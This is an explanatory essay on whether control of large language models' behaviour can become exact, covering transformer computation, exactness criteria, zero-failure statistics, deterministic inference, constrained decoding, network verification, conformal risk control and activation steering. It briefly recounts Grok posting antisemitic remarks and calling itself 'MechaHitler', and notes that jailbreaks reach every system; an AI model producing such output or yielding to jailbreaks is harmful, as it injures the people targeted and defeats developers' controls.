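# Can precise behavioural control of large neural networks become an exact science?

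## What would exact control of a neural network's behaviour mean?

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automated training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in those steps, which are called weights or parameters. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. Their developers can change how a model behaves by giving it instructions, training it further, editing its weights, or altering the numbers it computes as it runs. These methods often work, but developers mostly cannot predict how large the change will be, which inputs it will affect, or what else it will alter. A structural engineer, by contrast, can calculate how much load a beam will bear before anyone builds it. To judge whether control of neural networks could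 ever reach that standard, we need to know what a model computes and define "exact" strictly enough that a method could fail to qualify.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the design that most current language models share, does this. The model first converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. This is the starting state of the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The layers all have the same design and run one after another. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, according to *Principles of Robot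 Autonomy* (2026).

Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads collect information from the residual streams at the current position and at earlier positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can take up something from the noun to which "it" refers. A feed-forward network then works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ does this:

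h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores z into probabilities: p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)). The numbers the network computes inside its layers are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next.

The surrounding program then picks a token, either by drawing at random from these probabilities (sampling) or by taking the most probable one. *Failure by Interference* (2025) lists these as the two usual choices. The program appends the token to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

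The system is harder to control than all this addition suggests. Ferrando and colleagues show that one can write the final scores as a sum with a separate term for each attention head and each feed-forward network, and so measure each component's direct contribution. But a change to the residual stream at layer 10 also changes the input of every later layer, and those layers apply non-linear functions to it before making their own additions. The final step, which turns scores into probabilities, is also non-linear, so the same increase in a score can change a token's probability by very different amounts. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Adding 1 to the second token's score raises its probability from about 24% to 47%. If its score had been −4, the same addition would have raised its probability from 0.2% to 0.6%.

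### Why nobody writes the behaviours

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how a large model gets its billions or even trillions of weights. Researchers do not know how to choose good values in advance, so they start from random ones, give the model a snippet of text and have it predict the next word. A separate algorithm then nudges every weight in the direction that makes the correct word slightly more likely, and the process repeats trillions of times. Developers then shape the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule or a second model assigns a reward to each of the model's outputs, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely.

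No one writes a line of code that makes a model decline a request or admit uncertainty. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in September 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared making a model to growing something rather than designing it. So laboratories find out how a model behaves by giving it tasks and watching, much as one would with a person.

Quanta Magazine points out that researchers can read every weight and record every activation in a model, data that neuroscientists lack for the brain, but still cannot use those numbers to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. For developers, at least, the obstacle is therefore not secrecy or missing data. Researchers can also alter the numbers, sometimes with odd results. In some experiments, when researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts changed their behaviour and took over its function.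 In others, there was strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one place, yet researchers could alter its knowledge of that concept by changing a different place.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to the race towards more powerful AI, gives a public example of an intervention with an unforeseen result. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* recounts that xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated, and that Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and post antisemitic remarks. MIRI concludes that developers are left with trial and error and local patches. One incident is too little evidence for so general a conclusion, and the memo does not separate the effect of that instruction from the effects of the rest of the prompt or the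 training. The incident does show that xAI changed one sentence without foreseeing what would follow.

### Where a developer can intervene

The computation offers five places at which to act.

| Place | What the developer changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that the model receives, including the system prompt, a set of instructions placed ahead of the user's message | As long as the text stays in the input |
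| Output sampling | The rule that turns probabilities into a token, for instance by striking forbidden tokens from the list | As long as the rule is in force |
| Activations | The numbers inside the layers while the model runs | As long as someone applies the change |
| Weights | Selected entries in the weight matrices | Until someone changes them again |
| Training data and reward | The examples and scores from which the training algorithm computes new weights | As long as the new weights stay in use |

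Developers usually change activations through activation steering. They multiply a steering vector (a direction associated with some behaviour) by a steering coefficient, which sets the strength, and add the result to the residual stream.

Researchers use two other tools mainly for measurement. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is processing a true or a false statement. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, though some do not. Researchers can also use a probe's direction or an SAE's feature as a steering vector.

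### One output and a behaviour rate

"Control" can refer to a single output or to a tendency. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 70% of the time. Nobody can say whether the next answer will be a refusal without knowing the random draws, but between about 672 and 728 of 1,000 answers will be refusals, with 95% confidence. Fixing the draws determines the single output too, but the way to learn that output is to run the model, which is not the same as predicting it.

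Single outputs also change easily. If a mild intervention leaves a 99% probability that the model picks the same token as before at each step, and the steps are independent, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of staying the same word for word, even though the frequency of refusals might not change at all. For most purposes, it therefore makes more sense to control the behaviour rate, which is the share of outputs, over a stated set of inputs, that show a given behaviour. This is enough for a developer who wants a friendlier tone, but ensuring that a model never deletes a customer's database requires a rate of zero, or so close to zero that every output is safe, which is much harder to establish.

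### Five tests of exactness

Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's false statement in 40% of its outputs on a specified set of questions, and a developer has a method for lowering this rate. The method's control is exact to the extent that it passes five tests.

1. The result is reproducible. A second team that applies the same method to the same model finds the same behaviour rate, apart from sampling error.
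2. The developer predicts the size of the effect before intervening, for example a fall from 40% to 10%. To do this for any strength of intervention, the developer needs the dose-response curve, the relation between the strength of the intervention and the change in behaviour.
3. The error of the prediction has a bound. The developer can say that the new rate will lie between 8% and 12%, and can give grounds for the margin.
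4. Nothing else changes. The assistant still agrees with true statements, writes code as well as before, and keeps its tone. Any change in a behaviour or capability other than the one targeted is a side effect.
5. The developer knows the range of valid inputs, and can say, for instance, that the prediction holds for short factual questions in English but not for long conversations.

Let r(B) be the rate of behaviour B over a set of inputs D before the intervention, r′(B) the rate after it, and Δ the predicted change. The prediction is correct to within its margin ε if |r′(B) − r(B) − Δ| ≤ ε. The intervention has no side effects if |r′(C) − r(C)| ≤ δ for every other behaviour C. The range of validity is the collection of input sets D for which the developer claims in advance that both inequalities hold. Neither ε nor δ has to be zero, since engineers also work to tolerances. However, no finite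 set of tests can cover every other behaviour, and an experimenter who reports no side effects has in practice checked a few dozen capabilities.

A method can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a steering vector might lower the rate by the same amount each time someone applies it, but we might have to apply it and measure the rate to learn what that amount is.

### Sciences that predict without being exact

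A method can fail one of the tests and still be useful and scientific. In *A System of Logic*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill makes this point using the tides. The pull of the sun and moon accounts for most of a tide, and scientists can calculate that part for any coast. The shape of the sea bed, the shoreline and the wind account for the rest, and nobody can measure all of them. Tide predictions are therefore roughly right, with an error that nobody can fully explain. Astronomy was once in the same position. By Mill's account, it became exact when its laws covered all the causes at work, including the small ones, and specified how much each contributed to the effect.

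Mill also anticipated the difference between one output and a rate. A statement that is only probable about a person picked at random can be certain about the conduct of a large population, and he thought that was sufficient for political and social purposes. But he held that such approximate rules become properly scientific only when someone derives them from the underlying causes, because the derivation shows where a rule stops holding and lets people work out new rules for new circumstances. For a language model, this condition is the test of known range. A developer could draw a dose-response curve from measurements alone, but would not know from them how far the curve extends beyond the measured inputs.

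The logicians Helmer and Rescher (1959) argued in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* that all science aims to explain and predict objectively, but that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure only in the exact sciences. For example, the laws that explain the last eclipse also yield the date of the next one. The paper's 1960 RAND reissue (Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher, 1960) counts engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact. Because explanation and prediction differ in structure in these fields, Helmer and Rescher saw room for other predictive tools, such as expert judgement and simulation. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, write that, for Helmer, a prediction does not need a strict logical derivation from laws, and good explanations and good predictions have to meet different conditions.

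Developers of neural networks might learn from past trials to forecast an intervention's effect reliably without understanding the mechanism, as physicians did with many drugs. They might also explain a mechanism convincingly and still be unable to predict what will happen when they alter it. The five tests assess only the forecast, so a purely empirical method could in principle pass them, though Mill's argument suggests that it would have difficulty with the range of valid inputs.

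### The rule of three

When the target is a behaviour rate of zero, the usual evidence is a run of trials without a failure. By the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, that value is about 3/n when p is small. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 0.1%, and an assistant that handles a million such requests a day could fail a thousand times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

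Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulators expect drug companies to apply it to harms that never appeared in their trials. The bound can easily come out too low, for example when some events go undetected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no events" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If an automated grader catches only half of a model's failures, the 3,000 trials with no detected failures support a bound of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

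Independence matters more. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* covers trials in which young children received repeated applications of varnish and none had a related adverse event. Applications to the same child are not independent trials, and with no events the researchers could not estimate the correlation between them. They therefore calculated the bound for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. Tests of language models often have the same structure. If the 3,000 outputs come from 30 prompts sampled 100 times each, a correlation of 1 leaves only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10%. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction leaves the equivalent of about 59 independent trials and a bound of about 5%.

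All these figures hold only if the trials are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. Once a model is public, some users deliberately search for inputs that make it fail. MIRI maintains that a few words of the right text have been enough to "jailbreak" every AI system so far, that is, to make it behave in ways its developer tried to prevent, and that users often find such text within hours of a release. A 0.1% bound on the failure rate for ordinary customer questions does not limit the failure rate for prompts chosen because they cause failures.

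## Which properties of a model's output can already be guaranteed?

A run of successful tests bounds the failure rate only on inputs like those tested, but engineers can guarantee more for a few properties. They can make a model return identical text whenever it receives the same prompt, force its output to follow a grammar, prove that a network's output stays within set limits for a whole region of inputs, and cap an average error rate. Each guarantee has conditions and covers something narrower than what people usually mean by a model's behaviour.

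### Identical output from identical input

The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into picking each token. Even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different answers, including when people run a model on their own hardware. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this to the order in which computers add numbers.

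Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. When Thinking Machines Lab repeatedly shuffled a list of eight numbers and added them up, it got 102 different sums.

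The same request can produce different results because the order of additions depends on how many other people are using the server. The server processes users' requests together in batches. With a small batch, the software may split each long sum among several cores to keep them busy and then add up the parts. With a large batch, one core can do the whole sum. Another common explanation is that parallel cores add their results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the operations needed to run a language model do not work that way, and that a GPU repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data returns the same result to the last bit.

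The resulting differences are tiny, but they decide which token the model picks when two are almost tied for first place, and the model then continues a different text. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued by saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

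The remedy is batch-invariant computation, which fixes the order of additions whatever the batch size. In the attention layers, for example, the usual software might divide a sum over 1,000 positions into four parts of 250, and choose a different number of parts when the load changes. The batch-invariant version keeps the part size fixed, here at 256, which gives three full parts and a remainder of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. It also made the computation slower. A test workload on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to the attention code.

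LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the method within weeks. The slowdown can be greater in busy services. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that requires determinism forces its whole batch through the slower code and can cut the server's output by 56%. This may be why operators mostly reserve the option for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) tries to reduce this slowdown by keeping most of the standard code, and by padding and scheduling batches so that their shape stays constant.

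*DiFR* (2025) notes that reproducibility is guaranteed only while the model, the software and the type of processor stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the guarantee also depends on the server's scheduler and its cache of earlier results, because they determine what the arithmetic receives as input. The guarantee applies to each prompt separately, so it does not limit how the answer might change if a user adds a comma. A model can also be perfectly reproducible and give the same wrong answer every time. For behavioural control, reproducibility is mainly useful in experiments, because when a researcher compares outputs before and after an intervention, any difference must come from the intervention and not from the load on the server.

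### Masking forbidden tokens

Constrained decoding guarantees that a model's output belongs to a specified grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are well formed (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025, *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*). Before the program uses the model's probabilities to choose each token, it removes every token that could not lead to a permitted output.

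In a simple example, a model has a vocabulary of five tokens, and a grammar permits only "Yes." and "No." as outputs. The table shows the model's scores for the first token.

| Token | Score | Probability | Permitted first? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps | 3 | 63.6% | No | 0% |
| Yes | 2 | 23.4% | Yes | 73.1% |
| No | 1 | 8.6% | Yes | 26.9% |
| . | 0 | 3.2% | No | 0% |
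| End of text | −1 | 1.2% | No | 0% |

The program replaces each forbidden token's score with minus infinity. The softmax function turns that score into a probability of exactly zero, and the remaining probabilities increase so that they still add up to 100%. If the program then draws "Yes", the grammar allows only a full stop next, which gets a probability of 100% whatever its score. After the full stop, the grammar allows only the end of the text.

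Real grammars are larger. Developers often want output in JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs, and describe the fields they expect in a schema. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one way to enforce the schema. Software converts it into a pattern, and the pattern into a finite-state machine, a list of states and the permitted moves between them. The software then works out in advance which tokens each state allows, so at run time it only has to look them up. This is complicated because a model's tokens do not line up with the grammar's symbols, so a single token may contain a quotation mark, a colon and a space. Park and colleagues write that existing methods needed tens of minutes to work out the alignment for common grammars, and that their own algorithm does this about 18 times faster.

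The guarantee is as strong as any in this field. It holds for every prompt, including those written by a hostile user, as long as no length limit cuts the output short. It depends on the masking program and not on anything the model has learned, so it would hold even for a network with random weights, but it doesn't cover the quality of the output. In the five-token example, the model put most of its probability on "Perhaps", but after masking, "Yes" had a fairly high probability.

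Measurements also show that output in a guaranteed format can still be wrong. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) compared several programs for constrained decoding on a task with JSON schemas. With one of Google's Gemma models, their accuracy ranged from 73% to 80%, against 73% for the baseline, so 20% to 27% of the answers were still wrong. The programs also differed on identical schemas, partly because the JSON standard does not settle where spaces may go and models are sensitive to spacing. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that, for every model tested, a grammar built from the specific schema gave better results than a general JSON grammar, which in turn gave better results than no grammar. The paper excluded one of its 100 test items because the reference answer was a copy of the schema, which is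 valid JSON but not what the task asked for.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains that a program can compute which next tokens keep the structure valid, but usually cannot compute, while the model is running, how useful the finished answer will be.

A grammar can guarantee the form of a model's output without preventing the outcome a developer wants to exclude. Suppose an assistant must never delete a customer's database. If it can act only by issuing commands, and the grammar contains no delete command, it cannot issue one, even when jailbroken. But if it has permission to update records, it could still overwrite every one of them with blanks. To rule out data loss, someone has to list every permitted command that could destroy data, in every state the database might be in, which requires analysing the database rather than the text.

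### Proving a bound for a whole region of inputs

Formal verification applies to the network's own arithmetic. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the problem as showing that no input in a given continuous set leads to an output in a given unsafe set. The simplest method is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers.

As an example, a network with two inputs, a and b, computes y = relu(2a − b) − 1. Relu is a common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The input a can be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and b anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1.

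1. 2a lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and −b lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. Their sum, 2a − b, lies between 1.7 and 2.3.
3. Both ends are positive, so relu changes nothing.
4. Subtracting 1 puts y between 0.7 and 1.3.

These few additions cover infinitely many pairs of inputs. If the specification requires y to stay above 0.5, they prove that it does for every pair, which no number of tests could prove.

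The bounds in this example are exact because each input enters the calculation only once. In a deeper network, the same quantity can reach a neuron by several routes, and interval arithmetic treats those routes as independent. If a later layer subtracts y from itself, the result is always 0, but the interval method gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. This excess width carries into the next layer's calculation. Suppose every layer replaces two numbers u and v, with ranges of equal width, by u + v and u − v. Interval arithmetic doubles the width of both ranges at every layer. But two such layers produce 2u and 2v, so the true widths double only once every two layers. The computed range is 32 times too wide after 10 layers and 1,024 times after 20.

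Verifiers therefore use shapes that record how quantities depend on one another. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents the zonotope as the next step beyond intervals. A zonotope expresses each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, so the unknowns cancel when the network subtracts a quantity from itself. In an example from *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019), two inputs each range from 0 to 2, and intervals alone limit their sum only to between 0 and 4. The zonotope records that one input tends to rise as the other falls, which narrows the sum to between 1 and 3.

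Zonotopes pass through additions and multiplications by fixed weights without error, but not always through ReLU. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates how, when a neuron's input range includes both negative and positive values, the verifier has to enclose the bend in the function with a wider shape, which adds error that later layers carry forward. The verifier can avoid this error by treating the negative and positive cases separately, but 30 such neurons could require about a billion cases. The general problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast in the worst case. Verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete: any property they prove does hold, but their result may be inconclusive. Some researchers hope to shorten the proofs by first reverse-engineering the network's mechanism.

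*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition between verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving that the network has the required property or by finding an input that violates it.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that each problem covers | Problems the winner settled |
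|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | One image, with small changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One small image, with every pixel value changed by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box of numbers around the variants of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |

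The result for the 138-million-parameter network does not carry over to language models, which are transformers. Attention multiplies activations by one another and applies the softmax function, and both operations are harder to bound than relu. The competition's transformers had only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, compared with 96 layers in GPT-3. Their designers had removed the images that a simple method could already settle, so the winner's score of 61.5% understates how often verification succeeds on such networks. Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 problems, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. A tool that always answered "proven" would have got the same score on these problems, because the designers had also removed the images with known counterexamples.

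The benchmark comes closest to language in its sentence classifiers, one of which has to recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A separate language model first converts the sentence into numbers, and the proof does not cover that step. The designers generated misspellings and rewordings of each sentence, drew the smallest box containing the resulting numbers, and checked whether the classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box. It did not in 662 of the 1,080 cases. Where it did, a user could still find a new wording that falls outside the box, because a box around known paraphrases only approximates "everything that means the same".

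Verifiers can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues list proofs that other programs can check as a long-term goal. Many tools also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds its calculations. When an output is very close to a limit, this rounding, which also makes chatbots irreproducible, can determine whether a proven property holds in practice.

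### Capping an average error rate

Conformal risk control gives up certainty about individual inputs and works with any model, however large. It needs a dial that makes the system more cautious, a score for how bad each outcome is, and a set of past cases with known outcomes, which statisticians call calibration data. Suppose a company's assistant attaches a confidence score to each answer and shows the answer only if the score exceeds a threshold λ. The loss is 1 if the assistant shows a false answer and 0 otherwise. Let R(λ) be the average loss over n past cases at threshold λ, B the largest possible loss, and α the rate that the company is willing to accept. The method picks the lowest λ for which

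(n × R(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. With 999 past cases and α = 5%, the company needs a threshold at which the assistant would have shown no more than 49 false answers, because counting the next case as another false answer gives (49 + 1)/1,000 = 5%.

The proof requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to automatically designed controllers, defines this to mean that reordering the cases doesn't change their joint distribution. If all 1,000 cases were shuffled, no one could tell which one was new. The new case is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss is the average loss over all of them.

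The 5% is an average over both the new case and the random selection of past cases, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), so a company with an unlucky sample could have a higher rate. It is also an average over all kinds of question. If 5% of questions are about drug doses, the assistant could get all of them wrong and still meet the guarantee, as long as it got every other question right. The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the assistant doesn't answer, so an assistant that answers only one question in five could be wrong in a quarter of the answers it shows.

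When the inputs shift, exchangeability fails and the bound no longer applies. Suppose that 80% of the past questions were easy, with an average loss of 1%, and 20% were hard, with an average loss of 21%. The overall average is 5%. If the proportions reverse after release, the same assistant with the same threshold has an average loss of 17%, and the company could not have foreseen the change from the calibration data. People who look for questions that make the assistant fail cause a more extreme shift. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable, but any such extension needs some limit on how much the inputs have changed, because losses on past cases can't be used to predict losses on arbitrarily different ones.

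The original theorem also requires that turning the dial towards caution never increases the loss. A threshold for withholding answers meets this condition, but many ways of adjusting a model might not. For example, strengthening an intervention might reduce false answers up to a point and then increase them. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases, and derives guarantees for other algorithms that can handle them. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) replaces the condition with two milder ones. The loss must change at a rate of at most K as the dial turns, and replacing one past case must move the chosen setting only by a small amount ε. The bound then becomes α + Kε. This might suit a steering coefficient if someone can establish K for the model.

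### Properties without a formula

In every one of these cases, somebody could write the property down as a formula: two strings are equal, a string belongs to a grammar, an output number stays above a limit, the average of a score stays below one. Few of the behaviours that developers care about have such a formula. To write one for "agrees with a user's false statement", we would need a rule that finds the statements in any text, determines which of them are false, and recognises agreement in all its forms, including a polite change of subject. (A formula would not always be enough, since for some properties of programs no general checking procedure can exist.)

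Developers usually rely instead on a grader, either a person or another model, to label each output. Conformal risk control can use these labels, so it is the only one of these methods that can deal with meaning. But its guarantee covers only the failures that the grader catches.

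## How does adding a vector to the activations change behaviour, and by how much?

Activation steering needs only examples with and without the behaviour, not a formula for it. It often makes the behaviour considerably more or less frequent. Three groups of researchers have recently tried to predict the size of this change with equations.

### The basic method

1. Write two sets of prompts, one with the behaviour and one without it, that are otherwise as similar as possible.
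2. Run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at one layer, often at the last token.
3. Average the recorded vectors in each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector v, which *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) calls the mean difference.
4. While the model writes its answer, add v, multiplied by the steering coefficient m, to the residual stream h at that layer:

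h′ = h + m × v

A negative coefficient pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Real residual streams contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average state is (3, 1) for prompts with the behaviour and (1, 1) for prompts without it. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). A new prompt puts the model in the state (0.5, 2). With a coefficient of 1.5, we add (3, 0) and get (3.5, 2). Suppose the rest of the network shows the behaviour with probability sigmoid(h₁ − 2), where h₁ is the first number of the state and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Steering then raises the probability from 18% to 82%.

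| Steering coefficient | Steered state | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 2) | 18% |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 2) | 38% |
| 1 | (2.5, 2) | 62% |
| 1.5 | (3.5, 2) | 82% |
| 2 | (4.5, 2) | 92% |
| 3 | (6.5, 2) | 99% |

This is a dose-response curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end. Raising the coefficient from 1 to 1.5 adds 20 percentage points, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only about 7. The curve becomes a straight line if we replace the probability p with its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which start at −1.5 and rise by exactly 2 for each unit of the coefficient.

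Adding the same vector has a different effect on a prompt with different starting activations. From the state (2.5, 2), a coefficient of 1.5 raises the probability from 62% to 97%, a gain of 35 points instead of 64. In a real model, the effect can vary much more between inputs, and for some inputs the probability moves in the wrong direction.

We could calculate all this because we made up the readout. In a real model, the readout is everything that happens after the chosen layer, and nobody knows its shape in advance. To predict a dose, a developer needs to know how steep the curve is, where it starts, and how far the dose can increase before the model breaks down.

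### Which activations to record

The recipe doesn't specify which text the model should be reading when the developer records its activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (*Where Steering Signals Come From*, 2026) tested this choice on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered the models towards mentioning a given thing (such as cats or coffee), towards a style (such as using many emoji), towards refusing, and towards readable nonsense. They used another model to judge whether each answer showed the behaviour and was still normal text. They kept the method of adding the vector fixed, and for each source of activations they reported the best result over a range of layers and coefficients.

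| Text the model reads | Success with the last token's activations | Success with the average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Ye and colleagues got the best emoji vector from activations taken just before the answer, when the model had read the instruction to use emoji but had not yet written any. Taking the vector from text full of emoji worked least well. They conclude that a steering vector is more useful when it captures what the model is about to do than when it captures what the model has already written.

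For styles, the two are hard to separate, because a model halfway through an emoji-heavy answer is also about to write more emoji. The researchers therefore also tested 16 tasks in which the behaviour is over once the answer appears, such as giving the opposite of a word. A model that has to give the antonym of "big" is about to write "small" until that word appears, and then the task is done. Vectors from before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that included it. When the researchers took vectors from text with both prompt and answer and removed the part that pointed in the "about to do it" direction, success fell from 52% to 31% on Google's Gemma-2-9B and from 53% to 33% on Qwen2.5-7B.

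This led to a better way to compute the vector. Suppose a prompt tells the model to talk about dogs and ends with the unfinished answer "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activations at the last word reflect the topic of dogs, but also the question, the chat format and the half-finished sentence. Running the model again with the same ending but no instruction about dogs, and subtracting those activations from the first set, removes most of what the two have in common. With simple averaging, this method raised success on Gemma-2-9B to 86%, from 60% with an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples and 29% with positive examples alone.

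All these percentages are the best of many settings, so a developer who had to choose the layer and coefficient beforehand should expect lower ones. When the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, vectors taken from before the answer still did better than those from the answer alone. The size of these differences is a problem for exact control, because two teams could both say that they "took the difference of means" and get very different behaviour rates. A reproducible method has to specify the source text and the token position as well.

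### Better directions and fewer coordinates

Subtracting averages is one way to turn labelled activations into a direction. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists four others: principal component analysis, linear regression, logistic regression and the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM).

An RFM first trains a predictor to estimate from the activations whether a prompt contains the concept. For each example, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the activations would raise the prediction fastest. It then multiplies each gradient by itself to form a matrix (the outer product), averages these matrices, and uses the average to train a better predictor that gives more weight to the directions that most affected the prediction. After several rounds, it uses the principal eigenvector of the averaged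 matrix, the direction along which the prediction changes most, as the steering vector.

Suppose three examples have the gradients (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). The prediction depends mostly on the first coordinate, but the average gradient is (0, 1/3), which points along the second, because the two large gradients cancel out. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose removes the signs, so the large gradients no longer cancel. The average of the resulting matrices has diagonal entries 8/3 and 1/3 and zeros elsewhere, so its principal eigenvector is (1, 0). Without the signs, the matrix does not show whether adding or subtracting this vector strengthens the concept, so *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* uses a correlation to decide.

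*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) extracts an RFM vector at every layer and adds all of them. It reports steering models towards particular human languages, programming languages, science subjects and Shakespearean English. It also reports steering towards several concepts at once by adding a weighted sum of their vectors.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AUSteer, a method that changes fewer activations. Multiplying activations x by a weight matrix W gives a sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by one activation xᵢ. Each column pushes the model towards different output tokens, so a vector that changes thousands of activations pushes in useful and harmful directions together. In a test on yes-or-no questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat got 70.5% right without steering and 73.7% with an earlier method that steered all 128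 activations from one attention head. Steering only activation 84 of that head raised the score to 74.5%, while steering some of the others made the model worse. The researchers tested one activation in four, so 74.5% was the best of 32 results, and some of its lead over steering the full head may be luck.

To find useful activations without trying each one, AUSteer compares pairs of a good and a bad answer. If an activation is higher for the good answer in 90 pairs out of 100, it gets a score of 0.9. If it is higher in 10 and lower in 90, it also gets 0.9, but AUSteer will reduce it. The method selects at most 100 activations and multiplies each by 1 plus or minus the product of its score and a global strength. With a strength of 0.5, an activation of 4 with a score of 0.9 becomes 4 × 1.45 = 5.8. Because AUSteer multiplies instead of adding a fixed amount, the size of the change depends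 on the input.

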